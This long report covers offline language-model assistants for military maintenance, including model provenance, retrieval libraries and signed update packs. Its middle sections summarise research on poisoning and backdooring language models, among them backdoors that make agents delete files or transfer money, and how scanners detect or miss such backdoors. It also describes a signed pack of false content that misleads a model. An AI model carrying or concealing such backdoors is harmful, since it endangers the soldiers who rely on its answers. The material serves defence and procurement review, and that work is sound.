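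The Raspberry Pi and its accelerator ran at a steady 7 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 70 seconds. That speed would suit a device that summarizes reports in the background better than one a soldier is waiting on. The paper reports a power draw of 1.9 watts at this speed, but elsewhere lists the same system's idle draw as about 3.5 watts, so the true figure is uncertain.

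The team ran these tests at about 22°C. A phone in a vehicle in the desert would start much hotter and slow down sooner. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains that a phone slowed by heat takes longer over each answer and can use more energy in total. The paper suggests that the software switch to a smaller model, or give shorter answers, when the device reaches a set temperature. A unit that switches models this way has to test both, and the soldier needs to see which one is answering.

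## Where the model and its training data came from

Several organizations work on a model before it reaches a soldier's laptop. One company trains a base model, mostly on text from the web. Another trains it further on military documents, and then others compress the result and copy it to the device. Provenance is the documented history of those steps. A mistake or a deliberate change at an early step can remain in the final model, and nobody can find it by reading the file, which consists of billions of numbers.

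### The chain behind EdgeRunner 20B

The developers of EdgeRunner 20B, the offline military model introduced earlier, have described much of its history. OpenAI trained the base model, gpt-oss-20b, and released its weights (its parameters) but not its training text. Much of the model came in a 4-bit format, so EdgeRunner AI expanded the weights to 16 bits before training it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. The company then converted the weights back to 4 bits with a script from Nvidia.

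| Link | What a buyer can inspect | What the buyer must trust | Document that should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Almost nothing | OpenAI's choice and filtering of the text | Summary of sources, dates and filtering |
| Base model | The weights and the model's behavior | OpenAI's training process and staff | Model card (a description of the model, its tests and its limits) |
| Military fine-tuning | Source documents and records, if the contract gives access | The models that wrote and graded the records | List of sources with editions and dates, and of the models used |
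| Compression | The conversion script and the compressed model's test results | That the vendor ran the script it named | Conversion log that identifies the input and output files |
| File on the device | Its signature and format | The program that loads it and the people who installed it | Signed release record and bill of materials |

Buyers know least about the pretraining text, and nobody could read all of it even with full access, since a model of this kind learns from trillions of tokens. Inspecting the fine-tuning records is more realistic. EdgeRunner AI keeps its test questions secret for national security reasons but invites US service members and civil servants to request an audit of them. The paper makes no such offer for the training records, so a buyer who wants to see them should ask before signing a contract.

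### How a wrong fact enters the weights

Language models did most of the work of producing EdgeRunner's training records:

1. One model summarized each document.
2. A different model received the summary and one section of the document, and wrote several questions and answers about that section.
3. Another model graded each pair. It passed the good ones, rewrote those with minor faults such as bad formatting, and discarded the rest.

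The summary in the second step gives the question writer context, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that including it produced more accurate question-answer pairs than using the section alone. The grader checked for clarity, doctrinal accuracy, completeness and relevance.

Suppose a manual covers two versions of a generator, and the heading that names the version is in one section while the table of oil capacities is in the next. The question writer sees only the table and a summary that mentions both versions, and assigns the larger capacity to the smaller machine. The answer is clear, complete and plausible, so the grader may pass it. An outdated manual on a website could cause the same error even if no model made a mistake, because the question and answer would match their source.

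EdgeRunner 20B was trained on its records ten times. Each pass adjusts the model's parameters slightly toward the recorded answers, but each parameter also helps produce answers on thousands of other subjects, so no part of the finished file corresponds to the faulty record. A soldier who asks for the oil capacity may get the wrong figure in a confident sentence, with no page to check it against. Retrieval lets the software display the correct table beside the answer, but only if the search finds that table.

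The paper gives no error rate for the training records. If 1 percent were wrong, 16,000 records would contain errors. Military experts wrote or reviewed the test questions behind the company's published results, but the paper describes no similar review of the training data. A buyer could ask for a review of a random sample. If reviewers checked 300 records against their sources and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent. The vendor also needs to keep a link from each record to its source page. When the Army corrects a manual, the vendor could use those links to find and fix the affected records before the next round of training.

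The Army's own earlier project is more fully documented. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe TRACLM, a family of models that an Army research center trained on more than 4,300 unclassified publications. They name the website the documents came from, the months they downloaded them (March 2023 and April 2024), and the model that turned the documents into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs (Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI). EdgeRunner's description of its pipeline names none of the models that wrote or graded its records.

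In TRACLM's method, Mixtral graded its own questions and answers, a weakness that EdgeRunner's method avoids. A model that misreads a table when it writes an answer may misread it the same way when it grades that answer. Mixtral also tried up to ten times for each type of question until a pair passed, which favors pairs whose faults the grader misses. Using a different model as the grader reduces these problems, although two models trained on similar web text may share some mistakes.

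### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful examples into a model's training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoored maintenance assistant could answer thousands of test questions correctly and give dangerous advice only when the trigger appeared.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training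 text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Placing 250 poisoned documents in the training data created a working backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

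In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked. A large training set alone is therefore weak protection. In EdgeRunner's data, 250 poisoned records would be about one in 6,400, and a reviewer who checked 300 random records would probably see none of them.

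EdgeRunner's pipeline may offer some protection because language models rewrite the source text before training and might drop an odd phrase. But a harmful behavior can pass from one model to another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker tampered with material that a teacher model had collected, and a student model trained on that material learned to leak data.

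These results don't show how likely it is that a military model has been poisoned. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and producing gibberish is a simple behavior that a user would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether subtler behaviors need more examples, or whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant. Their largest model was also smaller than gpt-oss-20b.

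### Whether more training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean military text may slowly remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave one model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. However, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

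Training designed to remove backdoors does better. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on a tool-using version of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They planted backdoors that made it delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions, then tried to remove each one without using its trigger, as a defender who didn't know the trigger would have to. A first round of defensive fine-tuning erased about 56 percent of the backdoors. After a second round, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 cases.

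Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. The first round erased only about 36 percent of them, although a second round again cleared most of the rest. Even after successful treatment, Huang and colleagues found signs inside one model that it still detected the original trigger. They could measure these results because they knew the triggers. A force that treated a downloaded model the same way would not know whether the model had ever contained a backdoor or, if it had, whether the treatment had removed it.

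### Searching for a backdoor

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the tester would have to type the trigger by chance. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for the trigger directly. Backdoored models tend to memorize the training examples that introduced the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized text, then picks out suspicious fragments and tests how each one affects the model. A true trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. It also makes the output unusually predictable. An incomplete trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact phrase.

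*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed harmful outputs, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the larger gpt-oss-20b.

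Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Bad maintenance advice would be harder to detect because it would vary with the question. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's sampling step on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 text samples from the model related to the backdoor. This result doesn't give a detection rate for the full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording may leave few traces in a model's output.

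A newer method examines a model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were small, with about 360 million parameters each, and the method could fail when an attacker had trained the model to evade it.

Both methods need the model's files, so a buyer can use them on an open-weight model but not on one a company keeps on its own servers. A positive result is a good reason to reject a model or investigate it further, but a negative result is weak evidence of safety, especially if the model is larger than those the methods were tested on.

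### Signatures, file formats and bills of materials

A digital signature lets a device check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The device computes the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. If even one parameter has changed, the check fails.

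A valid signature does not show that a file is safe or accurate. As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out, a publisher can correctly sign a file that contains poisoned content, and an old file keeps its valid signature after the publisher replaces it. The signature also covers only one version of the model. A signature from OpenAI on gpt-oss-20b would not match EdgeRunner 20B, because fine-tuning and compression changed the weights. EdgeRunner AI would have to sign the new file and record the hash of the one it started from.

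Some older model file formats can store program instructions along with the weights, and the computer may run those instructions as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use this to install ordinary malicious software. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite research showing that malicious files of this kind evade the scanners on model-sharing sites. Newer formats prevent this attack by storing only numbers and descriptive text. They don't prevent a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is a pattern of numbers. The program that reads the file can also have security flaws.

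An AI bill of materials lists what went into a product, including the base model, datasets, software and suppliers, with their versions. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe models and datasets. For EdgeRunner 20B, a buyer could use the published paper to fill in the base model, the number of training records, the training software and the conversion script. The buyer would have to ask EdgeRunner AI for the titles and editions of the source documents and the names of the models that wrote and graded the records.

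The list is only the supplier's statement, so it doesn't prove that it is complete or that any component is sound. It mainly helps people respond quickly when something goes wrong with a component. In mid-July 2026, the US Air Force told many large contractors to remove products of the AI company Anthropic from their weapons and control software by September 1, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Within a month, it told them they could disregard the order for now. A contractor with a complete bill of materials could have identified the affected products in an afternoon instead of having to question every supplier.

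Such documents may become mandatory for American suppliers. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, reports that Congress ordered a security framework for military AI that must cover supply chains and data poisoning. A new Pentagon team is also to set requirements for documenting how developers build their models.

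### Models from China

Alibaba's Qwen models are a natural candidate for local use because they come in many small sizes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used three of them in their Raspberry Pi tests. Whether a US force or its contractors may use them is more complicated than some summaries suggest.

The law treats DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, more strictly than Alibaba. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which AGORA reproduces in its public archive of AI laws, bans outright any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the firm behind it. The Secretary of Defense must have it removed from the department's systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The ban also covers AI from developers that High Flyer owns, funds or supports.

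For other developers in China, the law requires the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude models that pose a security risk. If the Secretary issues that guidance, it also binds contractors. Freshfields and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both say the ban already covers AI from China generally, but the enacted text is narrower. The Secretary can waive either prohibition case by case, for purposes that include research, testing and critical missions.

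Alibaba belongs to the second group. The Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026 (ABC News, *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD to Chinese military list*, 2026), and that listing is one of the law's criteria for a covered AI company. A ban on direct defense contracts with the listed companies took effect on June 30 (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). Alibaba denies having military ties. Downloading free weights involves no contract with Alibaba, so the ban does not obviously cover a contractor that builds on Qwen. The contractor still needs to check whether the Secretary has issued guidance on Alibaba's models and what its own contract requires.

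A model's origin can be hard to see in the finished product. A vendor can fine-tune Qwen, a Chinese model, rename it and sell it as American. A vendor might also use a Chinese model only to write training data, and the base model's name would not show this. A buyer therefore needs the names of both the base model and the models that generated the training data.

The rules depend on who developed a model, so they can cover one that has not failed any technical test. The backdoor research is not evidence that Alibaba has tampered with Qwen, because Huang and colleagues planted the backdoors in a Qwen model themselves. A common worry about Chinese AI services is that users' questions travel to servers in China. Running a model locally removes that worry, because a weights file cannot send data unless other software on the device does it.

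Caution about a model's origin is still reasonable. A developer controls all of a model's training, so it could hide a backdoor much more easily than an outsider who slips documents onto the web. Scanners miss some backdoors, and a government with influence over the developer might have a motive to plant one. The developer's home country is therefore relevant evidence when technical tests can't settle whether a model has a backdoor. But American developers also train on web text that outsiders can alter, so their base models need the same scans and records.

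### The case against commercial base models

Some critics think these precautions can't make a commercial model secure enough for military work. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) begins its argument with traceability, the practice of documenting every component of a system throughout its development. Military and safety-critical systems normally require it so that engineers can show that nobody has compromised any part. The paper argues that commercial developers can't meet this standard because they train on unknown web sources and rely on many workers to write, select and rate examples. Any of those sources or workers could introduce a vulnerability, deliberately or by accident.

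In their view, fine-tuning does not solve this problem, because attackers can bypass any protections it adds. They conclude that commercial models may be impossible to secure well enough for military use, and that armed forces may need separate models built without commercial sources. They concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and that attackers could still extract data from them by studying their answers. Their main concern is surveillance and targeting, where an error can kill civilians.

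Developers who adapt commercial models and run them in isolation emphasize different risks. Ruiz and Sell argue that a fine-tuned model under the Army's full control costs less to run and is less likely to leak classified material than a commercial service. FitzGerald and colleagues add that it works without a network. These are good reasons to prefer a local model to a cloud service, but they do not address the objection about traceability. Isolation keeps outsiders from querying the model or changing it remotely, but it does not remove a backdoor that was already in the weights when they arrived, and a soldier could activate one by pasting in a document that contains the trigger.

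A military that wanted to train its own model from scratch would need trillions of tokens of text for a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Ruiz and Sell's collection of Army publications came to about 80 million, less than one ten-thousandth of that. Most of the training text would probably have to come from the web, which would bring back much of the difficulty of tracing training data. FitzGerald and colleagues report that EdgeRunner AI is experimenting with training from scratch on its own military collection, and is studying models as small as 500 million parameters. The training data for such a model would be easier to trace, but the model would probably be much less capable.

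Khlaaf and her coauthors are right that nobody can fully trace a commercial model, and the later poisoning results strengthen their case. How much this matters depends on what the model does. For targeting, where a hidden fault could kill people before anyone noticed it, an untraceable model is very hard to justify. A maintenance assistant that displays the manual page beside each answer carries less risk because the technician can compare the two. The unit can reduce the risk further by limiting what the assistant can do. The backdoors in Huang and colleagues' experiments could delete files and transfer money only because the model had access to tools for those tasks. A backdoor in an assistant that can only display text could still mislead a technician, but it could not delete maintenance records or send them to anyone.

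## Building and updating the reference library

A manual page displayed beside an answer helps a technician only if it is the right page, from the current edition, with its warnings intact. The people who build the reference library have to get this right before the device leaves, because a soldier in the field may have no other copy to check it against. The table lists the steps in order, with a common failure at each.

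| Step | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Select editions | An old edition stays in the collection | A superseded torque value with a genuine page reference |
| Extract text, tables and diagrams | The software flattens a table or skips a drawing | Figures without column headings, or no result for a part that appears only in a drawing |
| Split into passages | A cut severs a table from its heading, or a warning from its procedure | The right figure for the wrong variant, or a procedure that omits "switch off the power" |
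| Index | The device searches with a different embedding model from the one that built the index | Results unrelated to the question |
| Label | Passages lack an edition, date or equipment variant | Two conflicting values and no way to choose |
| Have an expert sample the result | The expert reads ordinary text and misses the few dangerous pages | A mechanic finds the error during a repair |
| Sign | Someone signs a bundle that nobody has reviewed | Every device accepts the same mistake |
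| Ship | A transfer stops, or a drive reaches only some of the crews | Two crews in one company work from different editions |
| Verify | The device checks only the signature | An old bundle replaces a newer one |
| Activate | The power fails halfway through | New documents with an old index, so answers cite the wrong pages |

### Choosing and labeling editions

An outdated manual looks as authoritative as its replacement. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a doctrine test question that an AI wrote from an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the topic.

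The simplest protection is to put only current editions on the device, but a unit that owns an old and a new version of the same generator needs both manuals. Ordinary retrieval separates such manuals badly because nearly identical passages get nearly identical embeddings, and a version number in the question hardly changes which passage matches best. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a question about version 2.0 of a software page brought up the pages for later versions, and the 2.0 page ranked last of seven.

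Stuhlmann and colleagues tested language models on 869 questions about 882 document versions from open-source software projects. With ordinary retrieval, four models answered 34 to 58 percent correctly. One of the four improved from 40.5 to 85.5 percent when the software first identified the relevant document and version, then searched only there. Adding a record of changes between successive versions raised its score to 94.4 percent. The record helps with questions such as "when did this value change?", which no single version can answer because each gives only its own value. The gain on everyday maintenance questions would probably be smaller, because the team deliberately chose many questions that depend on the version.

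A filter of this kind depends on identifying the edition that applies. The soldier may not know which one does, but can read the equipment's model from its data plate. Each passage therefore needs a label with the equipment variant, edition and date, and the screen should display all three beside the answer.

Even the current, approved edition can contain errors, such as those soldiers reported through AIAM. In 2024, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Navy's maintenance guidelines sometimes misstated the time and personnel a job needs.

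### Tables, drawings and warnings

Most retrieval systems work on extracted text, which loses part of a technical manual. If the software turns a table into a line of text, nothing shows which number belongs to which row. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* by storing each of the 961 pages of a Cessna 172 maintenance manual as an image, which keeps tables and drawings as the publisher laid them out. Their retrieval model divides a page into small patches and gives each patch an embedding. It then compares every word of the question with every patch and ranks pages by their best matches.

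The team tested the search with 400 questions, 100 of each type. The table shows the share of correct pages that the search ranked first and the share it ranked in the top five.

| Question about | Correct page first | Correct page in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications, such as torque values | 77.5% | 100% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |

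Diagrams were the hardest to find, probably because they contain few words to match. In one failure, the search missed page 337 of a manual, which has the procedure for removing a radio antenna. It returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the installation, and four other wrong pages. The language model then made up a five-step procedure from the drawings and cited a real figure to support it. It left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off. A technician who checked the cited figure would have seen the right antenna but no sign that a step was missing.

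This method is demanding for a small device because page images need much larger indexes than text, and a search took about 12 seconds on a modest processor. The study used GPT-4.1, a cloud model, to generate the answers, so it tested a way of building a library but not a complete offline assistant.

Libraries that use extracted text depend heavily on where the software cuts it. Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, compared four ways of splitting 60 technical documents from a Nigerian gas company:

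- every 512 characters, with some overlap
- at paragraph and line breaks
- where the meaning of neighboring sentences changed
- at the document's own headings

Each method's score reflects how high it ranked the first useful passage (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on), averaged over 60 questions. Splitting at headings scored 0.64, while the other methods scored 0.56 to 0.59. It also produced 911 passages, compared with 10,685 for splitting by meaning. However, the paragraph method found more of the relevant passages overall. Every method did poorly on piping diagrams, where the best score was 0.11.

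Splitting a maintenance manual at its headings also usually keeps each procedure with the warning printed above it. If a procedure is too long for one passage, the software should copy the warning into every part. When it splits a table, it should repeat the column headings in every part.

An expert can then compare the stored passages with the original pages. A random sample shows whether errors are common, but a manual may have only a few dozen passages where an error could injure someone, and a sample will miss most of them. The expert should therefore read every warning and every table of torques, pressures and voltages, then sample the rest. Experts should also check the questions used to test the library. Ha and colleagues had a language model write their questions, then asked two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics to check them against the manual. The reviewers found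 several typographical errors.

### Manuals, forum posts and field reports

Some libraries mix approved manuals with material that nobody has formally approved. The Army's VICTOR platform combines the doctrine library with soldiers' experience, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026). A first group began testing it in August 2026, and the Army planned a wider launch that fall. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* describes how it works, based on an interview that Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, gave to WIRED. Soldiers post questions and advice on a forum, and a chatbot called VictorBot reads the posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used. The system draws on more than 500 repositories. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) describes the model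 as trained on information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but VictorBot's citations suggest that it retrieves at least some of this material when a soldier asks a question.

Posts can contain information that isn't in any manual yet, such as a setting that defeated a new kind of jamming last week. They can also describe a shortcut that worked once, on a different equipment variant, in mild weather. A citation lets the reader find the post but doesn't show that its author was right, whereas someone is accountable for the procedures in a manual.

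Language models give some weight to this difference, but not reliably. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, each attributed to a source. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. When the models could decline to answer, most still chose a side in most cases. Repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference for credible sources. In a library with one manual page and three posts recommending the same shortcut, a model could therefore follow the posts because there are more of them. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition effect by up to 79 percent with further training, though the models kept only part of their original preference for credible sources.

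Stronger labels can make a wrong passage more persuasive. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the trivia answers the model had previously gotten right. A library builder wants some of this deference, since the manual should override the model's memory, but the model will defer just as much to a misprint in a passage labeled "approved".

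It is safer to let ordinary software enforce the ranking of approved documents above soldiers' reports. The device can keep the two in separate indexes, answer only from the approved documents, and list related reports below the answer with their dates and units. If a report conflicts with the answer, the soldier sees both and can ask a supervisor.

Faster publishing also puts pressure on formal approval. The Army is feeding hundreds of hours of video into a language model to improve maintenance of its infantry squad vehicle, Defense One reports. NCMS's *Proximus™*, a vendor's description of a maintenance assistant that can run offline, says that technicians can update and publish procedures "in minutes" and that the model answers from approved content. Both can be true only if someone approves the changes just as quickly, and the description does not say who.

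### When AI helps write the manuals

The reference page beside an answer is a useful check because its content did not come from the model. The check is less independent if a similar model helped write the page.

So far the Army's doctrine writers seem to use AI mainly for searching and editing. Stenson reports that one tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. Another produced three paragraphs for a draft, and the writers kept one sentence. Richard Creed, the director of the doctrine office, promises that "Humans will review every line" of what the tools produce. The review catches errors. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the writers, says in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the most common hallucination is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones that turned out not to exist.

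PARA, a tool for producing technical manuals, sets up a manual's structure in minutes and checks the text against hundreds of rules drawn from military standards, according to Schultz (2026) in *PARA transforms Army technical publishing*. A built-in AI assistant answers writers' questions from those standards. Rules of this kind can catch a badly structured section, but not a torque value of 54 foot-pounds for a bolt that needs 45. A reviewer needs the engineering data to catch that error. Schultz reports large time savings but gives no error counts from before or after the tool was introduced.

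Suppose a model summarizes a test report for a manual writer and reverses two steps, and the writer approves the draft because it seems plausible. A soldier's device later retrieves that page of the manual and quotes it accurately, and the soldier checks that the answer matches the page. Once the writer missed the error, nothing later in the process could have caught it. An invented article is easier to catch, because a reviewer who looks for it won't find it.

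Shared field reports could also create false agreement. Creed told Task & Purpose that experts' weekly reports on the war in Ukraine go into databases that AI tools search for the doctrine writers. VictorBot also draws on information from that war. If the doctrine writers and VictorBot both use the same mistaken report, a soldier might find the mistake in a new manual and again in the lessons learned, and take the repetition as confirmation.

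Publishers could limit the problem by recording which passages AI drafted and what evidence the reviewer checked them against. Drawings, test results and trials on the equipment are independent of the model, unlike another AI summary of the same report.

### What a captured device would reveal

Some documents are too sensitive for a device that a unit might lose. In early 2026 the military's technology center for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) warned bomb technicians against uploading material from their restricted publication library into generative AI systems, including ones the Pentagon had approved. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* reports internal correspondence suggesting that users might be trying to do this. A Navy spokesperson said there were no known incidents.

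The library explains how to identify American and foreign weapons and make them safe. Brian Castner, a former explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) officer, told DefenseScoop that the library would reveal which weapons American technicians can take apart and which they can't. A spokesperson also said the material could help someone build or use explosive weapons. The EOD community is nevertheless looking for ways to use generative AI with its technical data.

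A local model removes the need to upload anything, but it moves the library from a guarded network to a laptop near the enemy. Whoever captures an unlocked device can read every document on it and use the assistant to search them. The logs may be just as valuable to the enemy as the documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recording sources and decisions locally so that reviewers can reconstruct each answer later. If the log also keeps the soldiers' questions, the enemy could learn from it which vehicles were breaking down and what the unit was planning.

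Deleting the library may not protect its contents if the developer also trained the model on them, since researchers have extracted training text from models' weights. Disk encryption protects a device that is switched off, but not one the enemy seizes while a soldier is using it. The surest protection is to load only the documents the unit needs for its task, and to delete old logs once the unit has copied them somewhere safer.

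### Three layers of protection for an update

To carry corrections to a disconnected device, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose the knowledge pack, a versioned and digitally signed bundle of documents and their search index. They separate three kinds of protection:

1. Authenticity: the pack came from an authorized publisher and nobody has changed it since. As with a signed model file, a signature and a set of hashes establish this.
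2. Freshness: the pack is newer than the installed one, has not expired and suits the device. The publisher adds a rising sequence number, an expiry date and the name of the embedding model to the signed part of the pack.
3. Truth of content: the documents are correct. This depends on the people who select and test them before signing.

They tested these protections on the Raspberry Pi 5 described earlier, using a pack of 950 passages from Wikipedia. They gave the device a valid update, nine attacks and a pack with false content. They compared a basic verifier, which checked only signatures and hashes, with a layered one that also checked freshness and whether the publisher had withdrawn the signing key.

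| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered verification |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a withdrawn key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a withdrawn key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
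| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with one altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Properly signed pack with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine attacks, and the layered one rejected them all. An attacker could exploit the older pack without forging anything, because a genuine, signed drive from last year would bring back every wrong torque value that the publisher had since corrected.

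Feretzakis and Papaspyridis got one of these checks wrong at first. Their layered verifier accepted a signature that matched any key on the device, then checked whether the key *named* in the pack had been withdrawn. A pack signed with the withdrawn key therefore passed if it named the current one. They found the flaw in review, corrected it and repeated the tests. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor to test with the same eleven packs.

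The full check took about 4.5 milliseconds, while computing embeddings for the 950 passages on the device took 29 minutes. It therefore makes sense for the publisher to build the index and for the device only to verify it. A larger pack would take longer to verify because the device has to read all of it, but verification would still be much faster than computing the embeddings there.

The researchers did not test whether an attacker could reset the stored sequence number, or whether the device would survive a power failure during activation. They also created the signing key on the device, which they note a real publisher would avoid. An enemy who captured such a key could sign packs that every other device would accept until it received notice that the key was no longer valid, and disconnected devices would receive that notice last.

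### Staleness

A device can reject an old pack, but it can't detect that a newer one exists and has not arrived. The expiry date helps by limiting how long the publisher vouches for the content. Checking that date depends on the device's clock, which may be wrong after weeks without a network.

Material on some subjects should expire much sooner than material on others. The procedure for changing a truck's oil may stay correct for years, but drone tactics go out of date faster. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* describes rapid updates to doctrine as soldiers gain experience with new equipment. A single expiry date for the whole library would be too early for the oil procedure or too late for drone tactics, so each subject should have its own pack with its own expiry date.

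The publisher also has to decide what happens when an installed pack expires in the field. If the software locks the pack, a crew may lose a manual that is still almost entirely correct. It is usually better to show a warning and lock only material for which an old answer is more dangerous than none, such as radio settings that an enemy has since captured.

### A valid signature on false content

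The most troubling result is in the last row of the table. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly using the original pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added the 150 passages to the library and signed the new pack with the publisher's valid key.

Both verifiers accepted it, and correct answers fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The planted passages matched the questions so closely that they filled, on average, 2.9 of the three places for retrieved text. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers also passed the device's later checks, because those checks compare an answer with the retrieved text, which was itself false.

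This was a heavy attack on known questions. The planted passages amounted to about 16 percent of the original library, and a human editor might well notice five near-copies of the same claim. The experiment doesn't show how few passages would have been enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that sells software in this area, although they have released their code and data so others can repeat the work.

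An honest mistake would usually appear only once, but the search may still find nothing to contradict it, because a well-kept library holds only one copy of each torque table. The publisher is the last party with a good chance of catching such an error. Before signing a new pack, it can run a fixed set of questions through the old and new packs and have an expert explain every answer that changed. It can also bar the person who assembled a pack from signing it.

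### What a unit can update in the field

The size of an update largely determines how it can be delivered. At 64 kilobits per second, a 50-megabyte pack takes 50,000,000 × 8 ÷ 64,000 = 6,250 seconds, or about 1 hour 44 minutes. A 12-gigabyte model takes about 17 days. The other sizes below are illustrative, and the times are again best cases.

| Update | Size | Time at 64 kbit/s | Reasonable route |
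|---|---|---|---|
| One corrected passage and its embedding | 6 KB | Under 1 second | Radio |
| The model's standing instructions | 10 KB | About 1 second | Radio, but only after testing |
| Knowledge pack | 50 MB | 1 hour 44 minutes | Radio on a quiet link, otherwise a drive |
| Adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behavior | 100 MB | 3 hours 28 minutes | A drive, after testing |
| Whole model | 12 GB | 17 days | A drive, or reloading at base |

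Documents are the part of the system that a unit can most sensibly update while deployed, because a corrected passage mostly affects questions about its own subject. New standing instructions would take a second to send, and an adapter could arrive overnight, but either can change the answer to any question, and a unit in the field can't repeat the tests that justified using the model.

The size of the index depends heavily on how the publisher splits the documents. In Taiwo and Yusoff's comparison, the index for the same 60 documents took up 15 megabytes when they split at headings and 170 megabytes when they split by meaning. Over this link, the smaller index would take half an hour to send and the larger one six hours. Publishers can reduce the size further by sending only what has changed, as a small pack with its own signature and sequence number. If that is still too large, they can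 send just the text. The Raspberry Pi needed a little under two seconds to compute each passage's embedding, so it could index a handful of corrections itself.

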